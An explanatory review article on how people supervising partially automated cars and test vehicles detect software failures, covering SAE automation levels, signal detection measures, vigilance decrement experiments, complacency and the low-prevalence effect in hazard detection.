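# Disengagements and driver vigilance in supervised automated driving

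## What does a person who supervises an automated car have to do?

In supervised automated driving, software steers a car and controls its speed while a person watches and takes over when the software gets something wrong. Most supervisors are ordinary owners of cars with partial automation, usually adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which follows the lane markings. A much smaller group are safety drivers, who are trained and paid to sit at the wheel of test vehicles that a company eventually wants to run with no human driver. In both cases, safety depends on the supervisor catching the software's errors, so the software does not have to be good enough to drive alone.

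As the software improves and makes fewer errors, the supervisor has less to correct and may become less ready to correct the errors that remain. That would offset some of the safety gained from the better software.

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). At Level 2, called partial automation, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but it recognises only some of the objects and events on the road, and the human has to deal with the rest. The human is still the driver at all times, even when neglecting the role. At Level 3 the car does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's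 seat need only be ready to respond to a signal or to an obvious fault in the vehicle. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to respond.

### The task, step by step

The supervisor first has to watch both the road and the automation. They can look away at times. SAE International's definition of monitoring acknowledges that drivers of ordinary cars look away to read a sign or tune the radio and still see enough to drive competently. But unlike an ordinary driver, the supervisor also has to anticipate what the car is about to do.

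The supervisor then has to notice when something is wrong. SAE gives the example of a driver who sees that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance to the vehicle ahead in a curve, and brakes. Often the driver has to notice that the car has not done something it should have, such as starting to slow down. Unlike a person driving by hand, who knows where their own foot is, a supervisor has to infer what the software will do next from the car's motion, perhaps with some help from a display.

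Then the supervisor must decide whether to step in. The car may be about to brake by itself, only later than a person would. The supervisor can wait to find out, but a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 95 feet every second. According to the safety researcher Phil Koopman in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, a person starts to respond a fraction of a second, at best, after they could first perceive a situation, and can take tens of seconds when the situation needs thought rather than reflex.

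Taking control is mechanically simple. The supervisor brakes, turns the wheel or presses a button, and a Level 2 feature must disengage immediately. The supervisor must then drive in conditions the software could not handle, which are unlikely to be easy.

SAE also makes the Level 2 driver responsible for deciding whether to have the automation on at all, both before supervision begins and after every takeover. This is hard to judge. Lane-centring cameras, for example, need visible markings, but Koopman asks how faded the paint can get before a camera can no longer detect it, and how a person is supposed to know when that has happened.

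### The owner and the safety driver

SAE's levels put these two people in different categories because they depend on what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do. A prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver has to supervise every mile. The difference is hard to see from the outside because, as Koopman points out, both cars contain somebody who watches the automation and is supposed to intervene when it goes wrong. He worries about companies that exploit this ambiguity to avoid regulation. But the manufacturer's intentions don't change the supervisor's visual task, so researchers studying attention should be able to learn something about one group from findings about the other.

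They do not transfer perfectly because the circumstances differ, most obviously in training. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers the training of test drivers for Level 3 to 5 prototypes but excludes Level 1 and 2 features. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's voluntary *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) outlines a programme that starts with selection and basic driver training, continues with training on the automation and a first period on public roads, and then has companies re-evaluate their drivers periodically. FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019) reports a suggested minimum of three years of driving experience. An owner needs a driving licence, and any instruction comes from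 the dealer, the manual or the manufacturer's emails.

A safety driver is paid to supervise the car for a whole shift, while an owner does it unpaid for the length of a trip and is usually trying to get somewhere. Autonomous Vehicle International's *OEMs collaborate to develop automated vehicle safety driver procedures* (2019) reports the consortium's position that safe operation is the safety driver's only responsibility. An owner may be distracted by children or a phone. However, an owner who finds the automation tiresome can stop using it, whereas the safety driver's job is to run it.

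The vehicles also differ in what they attempt. A prototype may drive whole journeys through a city, while basic partial automation keeps to a lane and follows the car ahead, although more ambitious Level 2 systems now make turns and stop for traffic lights. A prototype may also carry a second person. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a blog post from around 2018, credits Google with pioneering the two-person crew. One person watched the road constantly. The other, the "software operator", mostly watched the software but could cover for a couple of seconds while the driver shifted in the seat. Having company also made the work less dull. The post compares the safety driver to a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, but describes the safety driver's job as somewhat harder because it goes on for so long.

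### Two meanings of "disengagement"

Researchers use "disengagement" for two nearly opposite things. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and used the word to mean that automated control ends. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review from Tufts University, describes drivers who have so little to do that they disengage from the task, meaning that they stop paying attention to it. Ending automated control may prevent a crash, while a driver's inattention may cause one. Here, "disengagement" always means the end of automated control, and "inattentive" describes a supervisor whose eyes, hands or thoughts have left the job.

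Either the driver or the system can start a disengagement. *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving*, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also distinguishes driver-initiated from system-initiated transitions. Disengagements often happen for reasons other than software failure. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees switched the automation off because it steered erratically or ran red lights, but also because they enjoy driving, a passenger was uncomfortable, or they were embarrassed in front of other road users. The system sometimes switched off because its sensors indicated that the driver was not monitoring. Some drivers reported that this happened while they were supervising, and some never found out why the system had switched off.

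### Silent failures and takeover requests

A takeover request is a signal from the system that the human must take control. A silent failure is an error that the system gives no warning of, so the supervisor has to notice it unaided. Koopman stresses that Level 2 automation is not required to give any warning.

SAE has a stricter term, "request to intervene", which it reserves for Level 3, where the car can keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. Level 2 cars also give alerts, but the definition of Level 2 guarantees no such grace period. In SAE's example, the camera of a simple steering feature breaks, the warning message appears just as the feature shuts off, and the driver must steer immediately. Other failures may come without a message. SAE does not count a Level 2 feature's momentary lapses as system failures if they come from the limits of its design, so a feature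 that drives towards an overturned lorry because it was never able to recognise one is, in SAE's terms, working normally. The supervisor needs to know whether the car is about to hit something, so "failure" here covers anything the automation does that would cause harm if nobody intervened.

A takeover request and a silent failure make different demands on a driver. SAE illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people can notice without monitoring it, as long as they are receptive. Being receptive is also enough for a takeover request if there is time to respond, but catching a silent failure requires monitoring. Experiments on how fast drivers respond to a beep are therefore weak evidence of how well they catch errors without one. The two kinds of experiment are easy to confuse because both end with the driver grabbing the wheel.

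Records of silent failures are also incomplete. A failure that the supervisor catches can be logged as a human-initiated disengagement, but one that the supervisor misses causes no disengagement and may leave no trace unless the car hits something. The disengagement reports that California has collected from test fleets therefore leave out the failures that supervisors missed.

### Vigilance decrement, complacency, lost awareness

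People use "not paying attention" for at least three conditions that have different causes.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare signals as they spend longer on the same monitoring task. *Underload on the Road* traces the research to Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone, because a three-second glance away might be reasonable with one system but reckless with a less reliable one. Authors often use the word more loosely. Koopman uses it for over-trust together with the slow reactions that result, and Nordhoff and De Winter apply it to drivers who fail to monitor the system, whatever the reason. The narrow definition is worth keeping because a driver who trusts the car very little may still fail to monitor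 it out of exhaustion.

Researchers usually call awareness of the traffic situation "situation awareness". A supervisor who loses it no longer knows where the other vehicles are or what they are likely to do. The ISO (2020) technical report on takeovers also covers situation awareness, attentiveness and receptivity under separate headings.

A vigilance decrement, complacency and a loss of situation awareness can each occur without the others. A safety driver who distrusts a new prototype and tries hard all morning may still miss, in the second hour, a slow drift towards the kerb that she would have caught in the first ten minutes. Her vigilance has declined, but she is not complacent. A commuter whose car has behaved for months may pick up his phone as soon as he joins the motorway. He is complacent before his vigilance has had time to decline, so a rest break would help the safety driver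 but not him. A fresh, sceptical supervisor who spends four seconds reading a dashboard message may look up without knowing that a motorcycle has come alongside.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To compare supervisors, researchers need to count how each one responds to the events they inspect, such as a merging van, a bend or a red light. The automation fails in a few of these events and handles the rest. If it fails, the supervisor's response is a hit if they correct it in time and a miss if they don't. If the supervisor intervenes when the automation is handling the event, that is a false alarm. *H* is the share of failures that end in hits, and *F* is the share of the other events that end in false alarms. The miss rate is 1 − *H*.

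The hit rate alone can mislead, because a supervisor who slams on the brakes at every event has a perfect one. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two quantities. Suppose that each event gives the supervisor some amount of evidence of trouble, that failures give more of it on average than harmless events do, and that both vary along bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, or how well the supervisor can tell failures from normal driving. Bias, *c*, is where the supervisor draws the line for stepping in, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. The formulas are

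*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −(z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. A positive *c* indicates a supervisor who is reluctant to intervene, a negative one a supervisor who is quick to.

Say a supervisor corrects 90% of failures and intervenes needlessly in 5% of harmless events. Then z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.05) about −1.64, which gives a *d′* of about 2.9 and a *c* of about 0.18: good discrimination with a slight reluctance to act. Now suppose that the hit rate falls to 70%. This could happen in two quite different ways (the figures are invented):

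| Supervisor | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.18 |
| Discriminates less well | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 0.18 |
| Discriminates as well, waits for stronger evidence | 0.70 | 0.008 | 2.9 | 0.94 |

Both of the later supervisors miss three failures in ten. One has become worse at telling trouble from normal driving, while the other can tell them apart as well as ever but has become more reluctant to conclude that something is wrong. That reluctance is roughly what one would expect of a person who has learned that the car usually copes.

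These measures are harder to use on the road than in a laboratory. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires a count of all the harmless events that the supervisor looked at and let pass, and nobody keeps one. Failures are also rare on the road. If one event in a thousand is a failure, our good supervisor with *F* = 0.05 will make an average of about 50 needless interventions and 0.9 useful ones per thousand events. Researchers can stage many failures in a simulator, but this makes failures unrealistically common. *Underload on the Road* tabulates fourteen experiments with staged critical events. Nine of them had just one event per drive, which can give a hit rate for the group but not for an individual driver.

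Safety depends on both the miss rate and the failure rate, which is how often per mile the automation does something that would cause harm if nobody intervened. Multiplying the two gives the number of uncorrected failures per mile. With one failure every 1,000 miles and a miss rate of 10%, one failure goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times better, that falls to one every 100,000 miles, provided the supervisor still misses only 10%. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* proposes a similar calculation, treating the errors of car and driver as reasonably independent, but then acknowledges that safety drivers get more complacent as the car improves. How large that effect is, and whether it could cancel the whole gain, are empirical questions.

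## Does attention fall during a single drive?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators missed more as a watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *From Mackworth's clock to the open road* (Cabrall, Happee and de Winter, 2016) describes his laboratory version of the job, in which people watched a clock hand that normally advanced in equal steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then fell more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline in later experiments came in the first 15 minutes.

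In her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", which Cabrall and colleagues quote, Lisanne Bainbridge cited Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively when very little happens. That claim is stronger than Mackworth's results, in which observers got somewhat worse but still caught most of the jumps. For someone supervising a car, though, even a modest decline in detection can greatly increase the share of failures missed. If a supervisor who catches 90% of failures gets a tenth worse, they catch 81%, and their miss rate rises from 10% to 19%.

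### Stopped cars in the fog

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the same decline appears in a car. In this small experiment, 22 drivers spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated vehicle, watching for hazards that the automation would miss. The share of hazards they detected fell steeply, their reactions slowed, and they rated the job as demanding and stressful.

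In 2019 the same three researchers ran a larger version with 60 licensed drivers and varied how hard the monitoring was. The simulated car held 60 mph on a straight rural road in fog, passing cars stopped at intersections. Most of these stood clear of the road, but 5.33% stuck out 15 inches into the lane. The automation could not detect these dangerous cars, so they were silent failures. Drivers had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. Each car emerged from the fog 175 feet ahead, about two seconds away, and stayed visible for only a third of a second.

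The researchers varied the event rate, meaning how many things per minute the observer has to inspect, and the position of the cars. Drivers passed a stopped car every 2 seconds or every 4, and the cars either alternated predictably between left and right or appeared on a random side. Each of the four conditions had 15 drivers. Over the whole drive, each driver in the fast conditions had to inspect 1,200 cars, 64 of them dangerous, and each driver in the slow conditions had to inspect 600, 32 of them dangerous. Participants gave up their phones and watches beforehand and did not know exactly how long the drive would last.

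Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was about 88%, according to the announcement from Rice University, where DeLucia works. Detections then fell, almost entirely between the first ten minutes and the second. The researchers found no reliable differences among the three later periods. The drop from the first period to the last ranged from 6% in the easiest condition to 20% in the hardest (the announcement gives 7% and 21%). Drivers also caught fewer dangerous cars when cars came more often, and when they could not predict which side the dangerous ones would be on. How often cars came had the larger effect.

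The timing of the drop in attention matters as much as its size. If real supervisors behave like this, most of a 40-minute commute takes place after the drop, so the risk is not confined to the end of a long journey.

### Fewer hits, but fewer false alarms too

As the 2019 drive went on, participants also pressed the button less often for cars that had stopped safely. Since false alarms fell along with hits, the drop in hits may reflect a change in bias, with drivers more reluctant to press the button, rather than a loss of sensitivity.

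A small difference in false alarms can determine whether a fall in hits reflects reluctance to respond or a reduced ability to tell hazardous cars from safe ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that drivers start with 85% hits and 5% false alarms, and end with 75% hits. If their false alarms have fallen to 2%, *d′* is still 2.7 and *c* has risen from 0.30 to 0.69, so reluctance explains the whole loss. If false alarms have fallen only to 4%, *d′* has dropped to 2.4, so part of the loss comes from reduced ability. In the slow conditions, where a driver passed 142 safe cars every ten minutes, the difference between 2% and 4% is about three button presses in that time.

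Greenlee's team calculated sensitivity and bias with related measures that do not assume bell curves. They found that drivers became worse at telling the cars apart (sensitivity) and more reluctant to respond (bias). The change in bias looks larger, since time on task accounted for about 17% of the variation in bias and 6% of the variation in sensitivity, after setting aside the other factors.

The training may have caused some of the reluctance to press. In a four-minute practice drive, 10% of the cars were dangerous and participants saw on screen whether each response was right. In the real drive, the feedback stopped and the share of dangerous cars fell by nearly half. Participants who had learned to expect one dangerous car in ten would press too readily at first, then press less often as they adjusted. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that it cannot explain the loss of sensitivity,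 which seems right. Their 2018 experiment supports this argument. It also had more hazards in practice than in the main drive, but detections fell while false alarms held steady, which is hard to explain by reluctance alone.

A supervisor may fail to respond to an overturned lorry because they are reluctant to step in or because they can no longer tell a hazard from normal traffic. The result is the same, but the reason affects what might help. A reluctant supervisor could perhaps learn to step in sooner, while one who can no longer recognise hazards needs something else, such as a rest.

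### Too much work, or too little?

The two main explanations of why vigilance declines seem to contradict each other. On the overload view, monitoring uses up a person's limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it. On the underload view, the task is too dull to hold a person's attention, and their thoughts drift. Giving the supervisor more to inspect should lower performance and make it fall faster if overload is right, whereas giving them more to do should help if underload is right. Designers would want to make the monitoring easier in the first case and more involving in the second.

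A 2019 experiment by Greenlee's team was meant to determine why drivers' attention declines during a drive. Drivers who had more cars to inspect did worse, and the team concluded that overload was the likely cause of the decline.

This does not obviously follow, because even a fresh driver would make more mistakes judging whether a car sticks out by 15 inches, from a glimpse lasting a third of a second, when the next car is two seconds away rather than four. If the overload view is right, performance should also decline more steeply over time when the task is harder. The average drop was 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that they had too few participants to detect it, which is quite possible with 15 per condition. They therefore showed that demand and time each affect performance, but not that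 demand causes the decline over time.

The experiment also lacked a dull condition, since even its slow event rate was 15 cars a minute. *Underload on the Road* describes performance as an inverted U, in which both too much and too little demand impair it. If both event rates were on the overloaded side of the U, the experiment could not have detected underload, even if underload is what impairs drivers on an empty motorway.

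Drivers get worse at telling safe cars from dangerous ones both when their attention has run out and when they are thinking about something else. This loss of sensitivity therefore doesn't show which has happened either, although vigilance researchers have traditionally taken it as a sign that attention has run out.

In the questionnaires, participants rated the workload well above the middle of the scale and reported more distress after the drive than before it, which fits overload. But those in the harder conditions did not rate the work as harder, although they performed worse. Greenlee's team found this disturbing because it might mean that drivers cannot tell when the monitoring has become too much for them.

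Other researchers find that supervising is less work than driving. In *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), 28 people drove a simulator by hand for an hour and supervised it for another hour, doing a version of the same parked-car task. They rated the workload at 7.0 out of 20 when supervising and 8.2 when driving. *Underload on the Road* also reports that ratings tend to be lower after partially automated drives, but *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), the announcement of Greenlee's first experiment, warned that the expectation that automation makes driving easier may be badly flawed. Differences in the task may explain some of the disagreement. Scanlon's parked cars appeared every 4 to 6 seconds and stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, ten times as long as Greenlee's. The very high workload in Greenlee's simulator may therefore have come more from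 the brief glimpses of cars in fog than from supervising itself.

The idea of "passive fatigue" combines the two explanations by treating the dullness described in one as a cause of the draining described in the other. *Underload on the Road* uses the term for attention that drains away because a task demands so little. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, applies it to supervising a car on a highway.

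Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, tested the two theories more directly by giving supervisors something extra to do. They showed 117 people a 45-minute video of partially automated driving and asked them to identify hazardous vehicles. Some participants also had a secondary task related to driving, some had one unrelated to it, and a control group had none. If attention simply runs out, an extra task should make the decline worse, whereas if boredom is the problem, an extra task should help. Performance declined overall, but it declined less in the group with the unrelated task. The driving-related task gave no such protection. Mishler and Chen conclude that both mechanisms are at work, which is what their title suggests. Their result is better evidence than the event-rate comparison, because it concerns the decline itself. (Whether a secondary task is a good remedy in a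 real car is another matter.)

So overload and underload probably both occur, and which is more common depends on the road. A safety driver in a crowded city centre may resemble Greenlee's participants, while an owner on a quiet motorway may resemble the people in the monotony studies.

### Is the automation to blame?

Manual drivers get tired too, and neither the 2018 nor the 2019 experiment had a manual group to show whether supervising is worse. The same team later added that comparison in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024). Other researchers describe the detailed results inconsistently. Scanlon and colleagues write that detections fell in both modes, while Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, write that performance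 did not change in manual mode. Both accounts agree that only the people supervising the automation became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. Those people also raised more false alarms, so a growing reluctance to report hazards is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

Researchers cannot safely park cars in the path of participants on real roads, so they mostly use a detection response task, in which the driver presses a button whenever a small signal, such as a light, appears. The signal appears every few seconds and is unrelated to the traffic. Slow or missing responses show that the driver's attention is occupied or has lapsed, but researchers cannot tell which from the responses.

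Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) had people drive a Tesla Model S with and without Autopilot, its partial automation system. With Autopilot on, the drivers were less physiologically aroused and responded more slowly to artificial signals. In a 2023 follow-up, Biondi and colleagues measured response times over eight consecutive stretches of driving in four production cars (a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue). Responses slowed more over time under automation than in manual driving. They were slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attributed the differences between vehicles to the design of each car's interface. This is the closest result to Greenlee's from a public road, although the drivers were responding to an artificial signal rather than to failures of the car.

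Three of Biondi's co-authors on the 2018 Tesla study, Lohani, Cooper and Strayer, later worked with others and drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar data. In *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2020) also found slower responses and more missed signals under partial automation. But they recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) too, and found less alpha power over the back of the head. Alpha waves are a rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles per second that usually strengthens when people are drowsy or taking in little visual information. The weaker alpha suggested that the drivers were paying more attention to the road and had less to spare for the signal. The drivers also said they felt more nervous and more excited.

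A driver may be slow to press the button because they are half asleep, or because they are watching the steering wheel turn by itself and wondering what it will do next. The alpha result favours the second explanation for these drivers, who were mostly new to partial automation. But the effects were tiny, explaining at most about 2.7% of the variation, so they are weak evidence for either explanation.

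Some studies found no difference between driving with and without automation. In a pilot study, *Driver arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation* (2020), 28 people drove a 44-mile route in three production cars. Heart rate, heart rate variability, alpha power, and the speed and accuracy of responses to a signal were similar in both conditions. The researchers reported strong evidence of no difference, using a Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish such evidence from a failure to find a difference. In *This is your brain on autopilot*, McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023) recorded EEG from 71 drivers in four cars on two interstates near Salt Lake City, one busy and one quieter. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) calls the findings mixed, because the work of Lohani and McDonnell found no clear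 change in workload while several other studies found a reduction.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the null findings compare drivers' average alertness over a drive with the automation on and with it off. Greenlee's experiments and Biondi's 2023 study examine how alertness changes during a drive. A nervous newcomer could start more alert than usual and finish less alert than usual, and the average would show no difference. Measurements for each successive ten minutes would be more useful than an overall average. Newcomers are also poor subjects for studying habits. McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024) addressed this by testing 30 drivers before and after six weeks of practice, but that comparison measures change over weeks rather than within a drive.

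Still, the null results are some evidence that partial automation does not reliably make drivers much less alert within twenty minutes. Researchers who fitted dozens of drivers with sensors on public motorways should have detected such a large drop.

### Brain waves and billboards

Recent EEG studies have returned to simulators and test tracks, where researchers control the conditions. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulator experiment, participants drove manually for an hour and supervised automated driving for an hour, both at night on a featureless road. In the manual drive, they steered against gusts of wind while the simulator controlled the speed. Alpha, beta and theta power were all higher during supervision, as was the proportion of time that participants' eyes were closed. All four measures rose over the hour in both drives. The EEG changes appeared earlier than the changes in behaviour.

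This supports the view that supervising makes people drowsier than driving by hand does, and that driving by hand reduces the decline but does not prevent it. Participants' own reports were less clear, since they felt sleepier after each drive than at the start of the session, but not significantly sleepier after supervising than after driving by hand.

Whether attention falls may also depend on what drivers believe their job is. Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, tested 23 people in a prototype self-driving Volkswagen Golf on a two-kilometre test track. Each person did three 17-minute rides: one driving by hand, one with instructions to supervise constantly and intervene if the car failed (Level 2), and one after being told that they would get advance warning if they had to take over (Level 3).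 The Level 3 rides produced lower workload and more sleepiness than manual driving. The Level 2 rides did not differ reliably from manual driving. People who thought they had to watch therefore seem to have kept watching, at least during 17-minute rides on a closed track while wearing EEG caps.

The two teams interpret theta waves at the front of the head (4 to 8 cycles per second) differently. Figalová and colleagues treat them as a sign of mental work, so they interpret the lower theta in the Level 3 rides as a sign that the drivers were underloaded. Scanlon and colleagues found more theta under automation and interpret it as a sign of fatigue. Other research links frontal theta to both mental work and fatigue. If a rise can mean fatigue and a fall can mean underload, almost any difference in theta between supervising and driving can be interpreted as a problem with supervising. The alpha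 findings are easier to interpret, and the measurements of eye closure are easier still.

None of these measures shows where drivers direct their attention. Eddine and colleagues investigated this by putting billboards with company logos along a simulated highway. Twenty-seven people drove once manually and once with partial automation while a headset tracked their eyes. At the end, they took a surprise test on which logos they had seen. Participants looked at more of the billboards under automation and recognised more of them. Towards the end of the automated drive they looked at the billboards less, but they remembered them just as well. A measure of drowsiness would not have detected this distraction, because the drivers were alert but giving some of their attention to the billboards.

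In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) also found that attention shifts rather than disappears. They tracked the gaze of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator. Drivers kept their eyes on the road when driving manually, but once the automation took over, they looked for longer at a tablet that displayed information about it. This is weaker evidence about drivers who supervise automation, because a Level 3 car is supposed to ask for help, and the tablet was one of the places where those requests appeared. The researchers also compared driving modes rather than earlier and later parts of the same drive.

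### Is a car like Mackworth's clock?

Critics of vigilance research have long suspected that the decrement occurs because laboratory tasks are boring, such as watching a clock hand in an empty room. In 2014, Szalma and colleagues moved observers through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and their detection rate held steady. Greenlee's team replied that performance still declined in their own simulator, which also showed a moving three-dimensional scene. Realism of this kind is therefore not enough to prevent the decrement. But their result doesn't show that the decrement would be as large on a real road, because their simulated road was foggy and lined with identical grey Audis, which made the task much like watching Mackworth's clock.

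Cabrall and colleagues at Delft University of Technology used the most cited vigilance papers of each decade to list 18 features of the classic vigilance situation, such as a lone observer, rare signals, frequent irrelevant events and a long session. They then compared 69 vigilance tasks from 39 publications about driving with this list. Some tasks used signals and responses that belong to ordinary driving, while others added something artificial, like a button to press when a light comes on. On average, the artificial tasks had 64% of the classic features and the ordinary driving tasks had 36%. None of the ordinary driving tasks had more than 12 of the 18 features. The reviewers concluded that there is little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the published experiments on vigilance in driving.

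Much of the gap between the driving and artificial tasks comes from missing information. For 46% of the features in the driving tasks, the publications did not say whether the feature was present, against 13% in the artificial tasks. When these unreported features are left out, the driving tasks had about two thirds of the classic features (36 of 54) and the artificial tasks about three quarters (64 of 87). Publications gave the rate of signals for 80% of the artificial tasks but only 21% of the driving tasks, and for four in ten driving tasks they did not specify what the driver was supposed to notice and react to. The review is therefore better evidence that researchers have not described what drivers have to detect than that driving is fundamentally unlike a vigilance task.

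The reviewers also found that simulated tasks differed from on-road ones in ways that could exaggerate the decrement. Other traffic was present in 91% of the on-road tasks but only 48% of the simulated ones. Participants had to hold a fixed speed or lane position in 74% of the simulated tasks, compared with 36% of those on the road, where they were often told just to drive normally. Real traffic gives a bored supervisor something to look at. It also includes hazards that are much easier to see than a bumper 15 inches over a line, although the supervisor has to respond by braking or steering, which is harder than pressing a button.

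The largest difference is probably how often the automation fails. Greenlee's participants travelled about 40 miles and met a dangerous car every 0.6 miles in the fast conditions and every 1.25 miles in the slow ones. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of a more capable automated vehicle that needed its driver to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 60 mph, that is once every two and a half to about four hours, so a supervisor could drive several times the distance of Greenlee's experiment without having anything to detect.

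## Are failures missed more often when they are rare?

A supervisor who goes for hours without seeing the car fail may start to miss failures because they no longer expect any, even if they aren't tired. Researchers study this by varying how often the automation fails, or how often a target appears, while keeping the rest of the task the same.

### Steady automation in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a classic aviation experiment in which 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between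 low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied.

Parasuraman's team reported a contrast between steady and changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently unreliable. The result therefore doesn't prove that people monitor poorly because automation is reliable and failures are rare. They may instead relax when automation becomes predictable, even if it predictably fails often.

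The participants also did the monitoring with no other task, and then they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. So this kind of complacency seems to need competition for attention. A person with several jobs neglects the one that appears to be looking after itself. On this account a safety driver, whose only duty is to supervise, should be fairly well protected, and an owner with a phone and two children in the back should not. (The protection is incomplete. Greenlee's drivers had nothing to do except monitor, and they still got worse within 20 minutes.)

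Later studies came closer to testing whether rarity matters. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew manually while monitoring automated systems, and examined the effects of reliability, trust, experience and the complexity of the monitoring. Bailey's related doctoral work, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), concluded that when a system is highly reliable, a complex task and extensive experience may severely impair a person's ability to notice unanticipated states. People with long experience of a system that hardly ever fails have mostly watched it work correctly, so they have had little practice at noticing failures.

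Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied the extreme case, in which people monitor for a single failure. Researchers now describe a "first-failure effect", in which people who have seen only faultless automation respond very poorly the first time it fails. This case is arguably the most realistic, because many car owners may only ever experience one serious failure. It is also the hardest to measure, since each participant can have only one first failure.

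### Rare targets

Research on visual search separates the effect of rarity from other influences more clearly. Observers look at images and report whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag, while researchers vary the share of images that contain one. Observers tend to miss more targets when this share, called the prevalence, is low. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this low-prevalence effect in 2005. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one.

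Professionals also miss rare targets. The same article gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, in work where prevalence can be as low as 0.3%. Rarity does not account for all of these misses. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* puts the usual miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20 or 30 percent and attributes about half of the missed cancers to low prevalence.

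Rarity changes both how people search and how they judge what they find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which observers looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare and were quicker to answer that no target was present.

Drivers in a simulator were also slower to detect vehicles that were rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* describes an experiment in which Vanessa Beanland and her colleagues asked 40 adults to look out for motorcycles and buses. Half of them drove among many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half drove among many buses and few motorcycles. Drivers were slower to detect buses when buses were rare, so the effect does not depend on the target being small.

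In the study closest to a supervisor's task, *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed licensed drivers dashboard camera clips of real roads. Each clip lasted a third of a second, and the drivers were asked whether it contained a hazard that would require a response, such as a braking car, a pedestrian or an animal. Sixteen people each did two sessions on different days. Half of the clips contained a hazard in one session, and only 4% did in the other. After every clip, they saw on screen whether they had been right.

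Participants missed 18.2% of the hazards when hazards were common and 39.7% when they were rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity did not change significantly (*d′* was 2.31 with common hazards and 2.53 with rare ones), but the criterion *c* rose from 0.24 to 0.99, meaning that participants had only become more reluctant to report a hazard. In a further experiment with 32 people, the miss rate was 36.6% when one clip in ten contained a hazard and 56.9% when one in a hundred did. The last figure is imprecise because each person saw only five hazards in that session, so a single miss changed their miss rate by 20 percentage points.

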